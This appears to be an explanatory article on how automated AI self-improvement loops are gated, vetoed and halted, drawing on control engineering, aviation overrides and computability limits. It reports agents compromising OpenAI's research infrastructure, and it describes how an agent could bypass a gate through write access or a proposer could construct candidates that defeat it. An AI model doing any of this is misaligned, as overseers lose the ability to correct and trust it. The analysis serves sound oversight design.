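# How automated improvement loops in AI systems can be checked, vetoed and halted

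## What does it mean for one automated loop to veto another?

An improvement loop is a process that repeatedly proposes a change to an AI system, tests the changed version, and keeps or discards it. For most of the history of AI, people carried out every step. Software now does part of this work and sometimes all of it. Language models rewrite the prompts and tools they use, and agents at AI companies write training code and launch and monitor experiments. When a system also revises the procedure by which it improves, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

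An automated improvement loop can produce more changes than people have time to read, so engineers let other automated processes veto some of them. A process with a veto can block a change or an action but cannot choose a replacement. It may be a fixed test script or another loop, such as a model that reviews code under instructions that somebody revises whenever the model misses a bug.

How easily a change can be reversed and followed depends a good deal on which part of the system it alters. An AI agent consists of a language model, whose learned numbers are its weights, and a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and rules around the model that can change while the weights stay fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes. Harness changes are also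 easier to follow, because a person can compare two versions of a text file.

### A coding agent that edits its own instructions

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides a loop into three parts: a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that drafts changes to the solver, and a gate that accepts or rejects each change. The incumbent is the version of the solver now in use, and the candidate is the changed version that may replace it. If the gate accepts the candidate, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise, the old incumbent stays. The next round starts from the current incumbent, so a bad change carries into later rounds if the gate accepts it.

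Suppose a software company has a coding agent, the solver, that fixes bugs all day and takes its instructions from a text file in the code repository. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inserts its instruction file directly after the system prompt, with a notice that the contents override default behaviour. Every night a second language model, the proposer, reads the day's sessions and drafts one edit to the file. An automated check, the gate, runs the solver on 200 test tasks with the old file and again with the new one, and installs the new file if the solver completes more tasks with it. When an edit is installed, the company's programmers work with a slightly different agent the next morning, though most of them never open the file.

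One night the proposer finds that many sessions ran out of time while running the full test suite. It replaces the instruction "run the whole test suite before every commit" with "run only the tests for the files you changed". The agent now finishes more of the 200 tasks in time, so its score goes up. The agent also stops catching bugs that a change in one file causes in another, but this doesn't lower its score because the 200 tasks are small and self-contained and include no such bugs.

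The example is invented, but some products and experiments resemble it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memory. Customers choose whether the updates take effect automatically or wait for review. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes a code-review agent at the software company Warp. The agent works from instruction files that a second set of instructions refines, with human feedback in between. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an experiment with stricter limits. The agent made one change per session, a time limit ended the session by force, and only committed work was kept. The agent could rewrite its code and tools, but the framework reloaded the original instruction file at the start of each session.

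### Veto, override, halt, rollback and alert

A veto blocks a proposed change. If the gate vetoes the edit about tests, the old file stays in place and the proposer has to come up with something else the next night. If the gate could write its own line into the file, it would have an override, which is the authority to replace another controller's decision with one's own. A halt stops the whole loop, so no proposals arrive until somebody restarts it. A rollback restores an earlier version after a new one has been installed, as when an engineer puts Monday's file back on Thursday. An alert only sends the engineer a message, and the new file still goes live.

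People easily mistake an alert for a veto. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a framework for tracing authority in high-risk automated systems, counts a negative verdict as a veto only if it is enough to block something. A verdict that no later step uses carries no authority in this framework. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, itself a Claude model, reads proposed code changes before they enter the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A reviewer of this kind has a veto if its objection blocks the change, but it only issues alerts if an engineer can override the objection.

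Wu and colleagues also stress that a veto blocks only the path it governs, which seems to be the most important point for designers to understand. The gate in the example controls the nightly installation. If the agent also has ordinary write access to the repository during the day, it can change its own instruction file while fixing a bug, and the gate never runs. Anyone who claims that the gate prevents bad edits in general has to show that every workable route to the file passes through it, including maintenance access, recovery procedures and replaced credentials.

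Rolling back a change does not undo the effects it had while it was in place. If Monday's file is restored on Thursday, the faulty code that the agent wrote on Tuesday and Wednesday is still in the product.

### One action, one update, one run

A veto can act on a single command, a single change to the system, or the whole process. The time and information available for the decision differ by orders of magnitude among the three.

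| What the veto stops | Time available | Holder in the example | What the holder has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, such as a shell command | Seconds | An action check in the agent's software | The command and perhaps the session so far |
| One update | Hours | The nightly gate | The edit, and both versions' scores on 200 tasks |
| The whole loop or training run | Days or weeks | The engineer responsible for the agent | Trends over many versions, bug reports, costs |

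The edit about tests gets past the two faster checks. An action check would stop a command that deletes a database, but it allows the commands this edit leads to, such as running the tests for one file, because they are all harmless. The gate passes the edit because the score went up. Only the engineer, who sees three weeks of rising bug reports, has enough evidence to suspect the loop itself. However, the engineer is too slow to stop a destructive command that finishes in two seconds.

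Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, built a research agent with vetoes at both of the faster levels. Before every call to a model, the software compares the run's spending with a cap, four dollars by default, and can end the run on the spot. Changes to the agent's own prompts, tools and memory go through a gate:

- The edit may touch at most 12 files, all of them in the part of the system that the agent may change.
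- Scores on two sets of tasks, one of them held out, may not fall by more than a noise margin of 0.03.
- Running the candidate may cost at most 1.5 times as much as running the incumbent.

A gain of more than 0.3 does not go live either. The system holds it for a person to review, presumably because so large a jump is more likely to come from a flaw in the test than from a better agent. Passing a decision from an automatic check to a slower or more trusted one is called escalation. In six days of use, the gate made only one decision, which was to reject, on cost, a set of working notes that the system had written for itself. The design shows clearly how a gate works, but a single decision is very little evidence of how well one performs.

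OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the best-documented recent case of a veto over whole runs. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the container service that its training runs depended on. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by a further 59.2 percent, while other models' allocation rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. Wu and colleagues' observation about single actions appears to hold for whole runs too, in that stopping one run frees the machines for others.

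### The oversight hierarchy

Once a system has several checks, its engineers need to decide who may block whom, who may change whose rules, and who settles disagreements between overseers. Together, these decisions form an oversight hierarchy.

In the example, the action check may block the agent, the gate may block the proposer, and the engineer may stop everything. Neither the agent nor the proposer may block anything above it.

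Wu and colleagues distinguish the power to change a rule from the power to decide under it. The gate's rules are its 200 tasks, its time limit and its threshold. If the proposer can edit the tasks, the gate formally keeps its veto, but the proposer controls the outcome. Designers therefore put the evaluator, test data, permissions and records in a protected layer that the loop being judged cannot modify. Ganesan puts the scorers, hidden test data, budget and version archive there. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for including the records: a loop that can modify the auditing or rollback procedures may undermine oversight of everything it does afterwards. Where this boundary lies is a practical question for systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code.

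Sometimes the check itself needs improving, and then something else has to judge the new version. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, propose two judges for self-improving robots. A verification stage inside the loop accepts or rejects ordinary updates and may itself change. An evaluator outside the loop, which the loop cannot read, train on or modify, accepts or rejects changes to the verification stage. They separate the two because a verifier judging its own revisions could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better.

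Two separate programs can have the same overseer. Wu and colleagues group components by who controls them, so two checks under one administrator count as one. If the proposer and the gate run under the same account, anyone who obtains its credentials controls both.

Checks can conflict even when each works as designed. Say the gate accepts an edit that tells the agent to update outdated software libraries, and the action check then refuses every installation command. Under the usual cautious rule, any refusal stands until a person decides, so one badly tuned check can stop the work. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which deals with institutional vetoes over research, recommends that appeals go to a higher authority independent of the body that issued the veto. It also suggests setting dates for reviewing a veto. In the example, someone other than the person who tuned the action check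 would hear the appeal, and the refusal would be reviewed after, say, a month.

### Two kinds of error

A gate can let a bad change through (a false acceptance) or block a good one (a false rejection). Counting either error requires comparing the gate's verdicts with more trusted ones. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) defines the false-acceptance rate as how often a check passes work that a reference fails. Only false acceptances make the system worse than it was, so the paper recommends a separate upper limit on them where bad changes would do serious harm.

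A gate with a low false-acceptance rate can still install more bad updates than good ones. Suppose the proposer drafts 100 edits, of which 10 are good and 90 bad, and the gate accepts 8 of the good ones and 9 of the bad ones. Its false-acceptance rate is 10 percent of the bad edits, but 9 of the 17 installed edits, or 53 percent, are bad. Gao and colleagues measure the second quantity, the share of accepted updates that are inferior. It averaged 45.59 percent across their experiments with a gate that, like the one in the running example, accepts any candidate with a higher test score. A stricter statistical gate reduced it to 2.78 percent.

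A gate that rejects everything has no false acceptances, but it also prevents any improvement. Gao and colleagues define the gain from a loop as the expected difference between the final version's true average score and the starting version's. Under such a gate the two versions are identical, so the gain is zero, though the company still pays for proposals and tests every night. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is almost as strict, since it would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps.

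Rejecting every change is safe only if the current version stays as good as it was, and instruction files go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* points out that many lines in these files are phrased as commands but describe the code as it was when they were written, so they can become wrong when the code changes. A gate that never lets the file change will keep a wrong instruction in force indefinitely.

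Published figures often cover only one of the two errors. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That figure doesn't measure how much sound code the reviewer would have held up, which matters just as much when deciding whether to give it a veto.

### How much of the work runs without people

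*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by who or what validates the improvement. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal validates it, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. Loops with no human review were rare. However, the survey covers published research, and the most advanced loops run inside companies that publish selectively.

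OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 35 percent for launching them. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the company's newly merged code as of May 2026.

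People still hold the slowest and broadest veto. OpenAI's September report states that people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months also involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August, though, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

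## How do engineers let a simple controller override a complex one?

For decades, control engineers have let one program overrule another. A controller is a program that repeatedly measures a machine and sends it commands, as cruise control does with a car. The controllers that perform best are often too complex for engineers to prove safe. In the Simplex architecture, engineers pair a complex controller with a simple one that they can prove safe but that usually performs worse. The simple controller takes over when the complex one is about to cause an accident. Methods like this, which check and correct a system while it runs, are called runtime assurance.

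### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The architecture is older and began as a way to install software updates. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose line manager refused an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had stopped production. They wanted such factories to be able to install new software without stopping the machines, even if the software contained errors.

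*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is slow, but engineers have proved that it always sorts correctly. The other is fast, but nobody has proved that it works. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. It then checks whether the result is in order, which takes less work than sorting. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always correct.

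Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the machine would still be within safe limits afterwards. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides the architecture into a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a decision module that switches between them. They work as follows:

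1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the machine is safe and stable, the complex controller gets control back.

The simple controller can override the complex one's commands as well as veto them. A moving car needs a command at every moment, so a system that blocks one has to supply another.

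Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

This design suits improvement loops well because the safety proof doesn't depend on the complex controller, which a loop could rewrite every night. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the proof when they change that controller.

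The proof depends on the simple parts. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt them, that they run on time, and that they work despite every fault the designers have planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the simple controller and the decision module must run in every control cycle. If an operating-system fault crashes either one, the guarantee no longer holds. Hobbs and colleagues ask what checks the checker. Supporters of Simplex answer by keeping the switching rule and the backup controller simple enough to verify, which removes the need for a third controller to watch the backup.

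### Why delay decides how early a veto must act

Suppose a complex driving program steers a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second. The simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. A car with speed *v* and braking rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which here is 400/10, or 40 metres.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. If a car is 30 metres from a wall and moving too fast for any controller to prevent a crash, its state is admissible but not recoverable. A monitor that intervenes only after a rule is broken would brake too late to prevent the crash.

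Now suppose the brakes engage half a second after the decision to switch. The car covers another 10 metres in that time, so the override must fire at 50 metres. With a two-second delay, it must fire at 80 metres. If it relies on a person who needs ten seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, it must fire at 240 metres, 200 of them because of the delay.

Even 50 metres is too little if the driving program can accelerate the car during the half second. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car covers 10.25 metres, reaches 21 metres per second and then needs 44.1 metres to stop, so the override has to fire at about 54 metres. Designers commonly allow for this by shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change in the system's state and the length of a control step.

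Part of the delay depends on how often the overseer takes measurements. In a version of Simplex with three computers, two monitor the one in charge and can remove it. Sha and colleagues proved that this removal happens within twice the longest interval between measurements of a violation becoming detectable. If the slowest computer takes a measurement every quarter of a second, the limit is half a second, as in the example.

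A slow overseer therefore has to step in early, when there is less evidence of danger, so it will make more false rejections, stopping many cars that would have braked in time by themselves. In software, an action check can often hold a shell command until the check is finished, so the delay slows the work without making it less safe. Delay does affect safety when the system keeps running while the overseer decides, as with a training run or an agent that customers are already using.

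Engineers also need a rule for switching back. If the complex controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may cause the same danger again, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, in which the backup controller stays in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the passing of a fixed time or a person's approval.

All of this assumes that engineers know which states are recoverable. For a car approaching a wall, one formula can identify them. For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate a safe region in advance, but the calculated region may be much smaller than the true one. The system can also simulate the backup manoeuvre while running, but small errors grow the further ahead it simulates. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still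 treats knowledge of the recoverable region as the main constraint on a safe switching rule.

### Shielding, and events that no supervisor can block

A reinforcement learning program has to try out actions to find those that earn rewards, and some of those actions may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a second program, the shield, between the learner and its environment. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation of a safety rule the designers have written.

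One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and there may be no outflow, so three seconds can add 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When the level gets too low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. An algorithm derived both limits from the rules by treating the problem as a game against the environment and finding the states from which the environment cannot force a violation.

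A shield that acts before the learner chooses gives it a list of safe actions, which amounts to a veto. A shield that acts afterwards overrides the learner by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that this second, corrective kind has to stay on after training. When the learner receives the reward for the safe replacement, it has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe action. Even if the designers punish the unsafe choice, the learner may not give it up. Good behaviour with a shield is therefore weak evidence that a system would behave well without one.

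The guarantee also depends on a model of the environment. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres per second, the calculation no longer applies. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the method much more convenient, with software that writes the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training. But its demonstrations use small grid worlds, such as one where an agent must cross slippery ground beside lava. The software can write an exact model there because the world's rules are already written as a program.

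Even with a perfect model, a supervisor cannot block everything. Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham made this the basis of supervisory control theory in the 1980s. They divide events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. The supervisor also cannot force an event to happen, so it can veto but not override. It can enforce a rule only if no uncontrollable event can break that rule from a state it has allowed. If an uncontrollable event could break the rule, the supervisor has to block some earlier, controllable event. In the water tank, opening the valve is controllable, but people's use of hot water is not. Since the shield can't make anyone use hot water, it has to keep the valve shut while there is still room in the tank.

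The same reasoning applies to the coding agent from the earlier example. Once a faulty program reaches a customer, the company cannot stop the customer from running it, so a check meant to prevent the damage has to stop the agent before it sends the program.

### Why nested loops need different speeds

Engineers often put one control loop inside another. In an example from the International Society of Automation's *Design principles for complex process control*, a temperature controller operates a gas valve indirectly. It sets a target for a second controller, which adjusts the flow of gas.

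Suppose the furnace is 4 degrees too cold, and a change in the target takes ten seconds to have its full effect. The temperature controller raises the target by enough to close the gap. The gap would be gone a minute later, but if the controller measures again after two seconds, most of it is still there, so the controller raises the target a second time, and then a third. When all these increases take effect, the furnace overheats, and the controller overcorrects in the other direction. To avoid this, engineers make the inner loop settle well before the outer loop acts again.

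An improvement loop can have the same problem. Suppose bug reports about a new instruction file take a week to arrive, and an engineer tightens the nightly gate every morning in response to the latest ones. The engineer will have tightened the gate about seven times before the reports reflect the first change, and by then the gate may reject almost everything. Adjusting the gate weekly or monthly would work better, even though it seems less responsive.

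ISA recommends having no inner loop by default, because each additional controller makes a process less stable. It makes an exception where an inner loop would substantially speed up a slow process or make its response more regular. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with four layers, for stability, guidance, the route and the mission, each with its own monitor and backup. These clearly different jobs are a better reason to add overseers than a general wish for more safety.

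### Two aircraft that took control from their pilots

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The pilot is the complex controller that nobody can verify. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic ground collision avoidance system rescued a student pilot in May 2016. The pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor called over the radio for the third time, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*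 credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

In *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog (2009), who managed the project at NASA, ranks preventing collisions as the collision-avoidance system's third priority, below doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system may act only if there is reasonable certainty that it won't make matters worse. For example, an introduction by the FAA VAIL Project says that the system inhibits itself if it can't verify the readings from its orientation sensors, because it might otherwise steer the aircraft into the ground.

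The designers also took care that the system did not act too early. One pilot thought that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers measured how much time remained before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and from this the designers concluded that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance.

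The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added it because larger engines affected the aircraft's stability in rare conditions, according to the pilot Albright (2019). On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. MCAS had relied on a single sensor, which supplied wrong data (Associated Press, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019). A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

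Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash lists nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. MCAS also activated repeatedly, and nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction. The safety of the override thus depended on the pilots being able to override it in turn, and the designers had underestimated how long they would take to respond.

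Both systems could take control from a pilot, so that ability alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. The F-16's designers required the system to check its own inputs, end its manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft was clear of the ground, and let the pilot interrupt it. After the Lion Air report, Boeing said MCAS would compare both of the aircraft's sensors, according to World of Aviation. The F-16's system cannot save an unconscious pilot if it inhibits itself, but most of the time a capable pilot is still flying.

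To avoid doing harm, an update gate that has a fault should normally keep the current version, because the candidate is untested. Auto GCAS has the opposite default and lets the pilot's commands through when it has a fault. A company can easily get the gate's default wrong, for instance if its installation script treats a crashed test as a pass.

### Code and weights have no known safe region

Sha and colleagues designed Simplex for software upgrades, but it may not suit improvement loops without changes. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. The researchers invited the audience to insert any bugs they wanted into the control program, and the bugs could not make the control worse. This worked because the safety check monitored the pendulum rather than the program. Physics determines the positions and speeds from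 which the simple controller can still keep the pole from falling.

A coding agent has no equivalent of the pole's angle. The closest thing is a test score, but nobody can tell from a score of 150 out of 200 whether the agent is about to cause harm, or whether a fallback could still prevent it. There is also no useful measure of distance from failure. A monitor can act when a car passes the 50-metre mark, before it reaches the wall, but one edited line can turn a careful agent into a careless one with no intermediate stage to detect.

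Simplex does carry over well to quantities with known limits, such as spending under Ganesan's four-dollar cap. If one call to a model can cost up to 30 cents, a guard must refuse new calls once spending passes $3.70 to keep the total within the cap. This is the same calculation as for the 50 metres. The guard protects the budget but not the quality of the agent's work.

The fallback is also weaker. When an update goes wrong, a company usually returns to the previous version, if it can restore it, but nobody has proved that version safe. The 777's backup drew on over 25 years of service, whereas the previous instruction file may have been in use for a day. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance, but only by checking safety as the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues describe how this can work. A monitor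 tests each new backup plan, and the system keeps the last one that passed. The monitor has to predict where each plan leads, and engineers know how to do that for an aircraft but not for a rewritten agent.

The 1995 upgrade procedure is easier to borrow. The system first runs the new program beside the old one and monitors the new one's output without using it. The new program takes over only once its output has settled, and the old one returns if the switch fails. A software company could likewise assign the same bugs to the candidate and the incumbent for a week and compare their fixes before installing anything. It could also fall back on a version with a longer record than last night's, though old instruction files go out of date.

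## Can an automatic gate guarantee that every change it accepts is an improvement?

A gate can guarantee that every change it accepts is an improvement if it requires a mathematical proof that the change helps, but it will also reject many good changes that it has no proof for. Computer scientists call a gate sound if every change it accepts is an improvement, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Having both properties is difficult, though either is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

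### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, a formula that measures how well it is doing. While the problem-solving program works on the task, a second program searches possible rewrites and proofs. When the second program finds a proof that a rewrite gives higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged, the machine switches to it.

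If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching for something better. A proof that switching is worthwhile therefore also shows that switching beats waiting for any alternative the search might find later. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one.

The guarantee depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes that they are consistent, so they never lead to a contradiction. They also have to be true, because a valid proof from a false description of the environment can support a harmful change. To use such a gate on the coding agent from the earlier example, the company would need axioms that nobody knows how to write, describing how a language model responds to each possible instruction and what the programmers will ask of it.

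Schmidhuber accepted that the machine would have to ignore improvements it could not prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a gate misses infinitely many of them. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. To prove that a candidate improves on an incumbent, the gate must prove that the incumbent will never output 1. Running the incumbent for a year doesn't settle this, because it might output 1 the next day.

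The gate must miss infinitely many true improvements. A computer could list every change the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs in order of length, but no computer can list every true improvement. Anyone with such a list could find out whether a given program will ever output 1, by running the program and reading the list at the same time until one of them gave the answer. That would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish), which no computer can do. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, someone could complete its list by adding them by hand.

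A Gödel machine cannot approve some changes that look harmless. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider a successor that checks proofs with the same axioms and rules as the current machine. To approve it, the machine must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. This would amount to proving that its own axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do that. Researchers call the problem the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

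One partial solution is a stack of eight proof systems, each strong enough to prove that the one below it is sound. The machine moves down one level with each rewrite, so after seven rewrites it can't justify another. A more promising version uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which can prove the next one sound, but only for statements of a limited form.

If the machine instead assumes that its successors reason correctly, it may put off its goal forever. Suppose its goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. The machine can argue that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. It therefore waits, every successor does the same, and nobody ever presses the button. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to systems that reason with probabilities,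 and they sketch first positive results. But Fallenstein and Soares mention an earlier probabilistic system that could put off pressing the button in almost the same way.

Proving a narrower property, such as safety, is more practical than proving improvement, though a safe change may still make a model worse at its job. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) built a gate for changes to the weights of GPT-2, a small language model. If the current version has a known safety margin, and there is a limit on how much its behaviour can change per unit of change in its weights, then any weight change smaller than the margin divided by that limit is safe. The gate accepted about 35 percent of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones, provided that an estimate of the limit was right.

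### Why no gate is both sound and complete

Moser and colleagues also ask whether any automatic gate, with or without proofs, could be both sound and complete. In their model, the incumbent and the candidate are programs, and each has a true score that may be impossible to compute. The gate is also a program, which reads the code of both and must always finish with a verdict.

Suppose that somebody has built a sound and complete gate for the simple score above, which is 1 for a program that stops and outputs 1 and 0 for any other. Let the incumbent be a program that outputs 0. Now take a candidate that works as follows:

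1. It runs the gate on the incumbent and a copy of its own code.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so the acceptance is false. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and is better than the incumbent, so the rejection is false. The gate must either accept or reject, so no gate can be both sound and complete.

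The candidate needs access to its own code. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program like this candidate exists. The gate must also finish running, or the candidate would wait forever for a verdict, but every usable gate does finish.

The argument also applies to any other score that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, provided that one possible behaviour scores higher than another. An agent's success rate on a set of tasks meets both conditions.

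Henry Rice proved a very similar result in 1953. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Being better than a fixed incumbent is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others don't, so the theorem applies to it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's and that their methods are classical. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

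*The Self-Improvement Problem* goes further than Rice's theorem by showing how to construct, for any given gate, a candidate that defeats it. The construction shows why a proposer that can predict the gate is dangerous, since it can draft changes whose behaviour depends on the verdict. The paper also covers a task that looks easier, which is to find one improvement whenever the proposer offers any. A company might be content with a search program that does this, because it doesn't need a correct verdict on every candidate.

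Moser and colleagues prove that this is impossible too, even if the search program can read the proposer's code. Their proposer offers only copies of the incumbent and one other candidate, which outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 if it doesn't. Either choice is a mistake, because the candidate is no improvement if it is picked and the only improvement on offer if it isn't.

### Randomness, secrecy, memory and human reviewers

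The theorem also rules out a gate that flips coins and gives the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs, even though a proposer cannot know in advance what such a gate will decide. A computer could run the gate with every possible sequence of coin flips, work out the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least half. This procedure would always be right and would involve no chance, which the theorem shows is impossible.

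Running a random check many times makes its verdicts more consistent, but it doesn't correct a mistaken standard. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers checks that accept each good change at least two-thirds of the time and each bad one at most a third of the time. By Lu's formula, the majority verdict of 101 independent runs of such a check is wrong less than 0.4 percent of the time. But if a reviewing model accepts a particular bad edit 70 percent of the time, the majority will accept it almost every time. Repeated calls to the same model also may not be independent, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

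Keeping the gate's code secret gives some protection, because a proposer that cannot see the code cannot deliberately construct the candidate that defeats it. But that candidate still exists, and the proposer may come across it by accident. The protection also weakens with use. In the running example, the proposer can see every morning whether the gate installed its edit, and after enough verdicts it may be able to predict the next one.

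A gate with a memory can change its standards after every decision, but whatever state it is in, some candidate defeats it.

The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because Moser and colleagues do not treat it as a program that always finishes. They see this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. For example, an engineer might know about a customer's complaint that none of the tests reflect. But the exemption doesn't show that people judge changes reliably. An engineer can't watch a program forever either, and Schmidhuber argues that people have no fundamental advantage over a Gödel machine when no proof exists. If a computer could reproduce an engineer's verdicts exactly, the theorems would apply to the engineer too. Experiments are needed to find out how often human reviewers are right.

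### What bounded tests can guarantee

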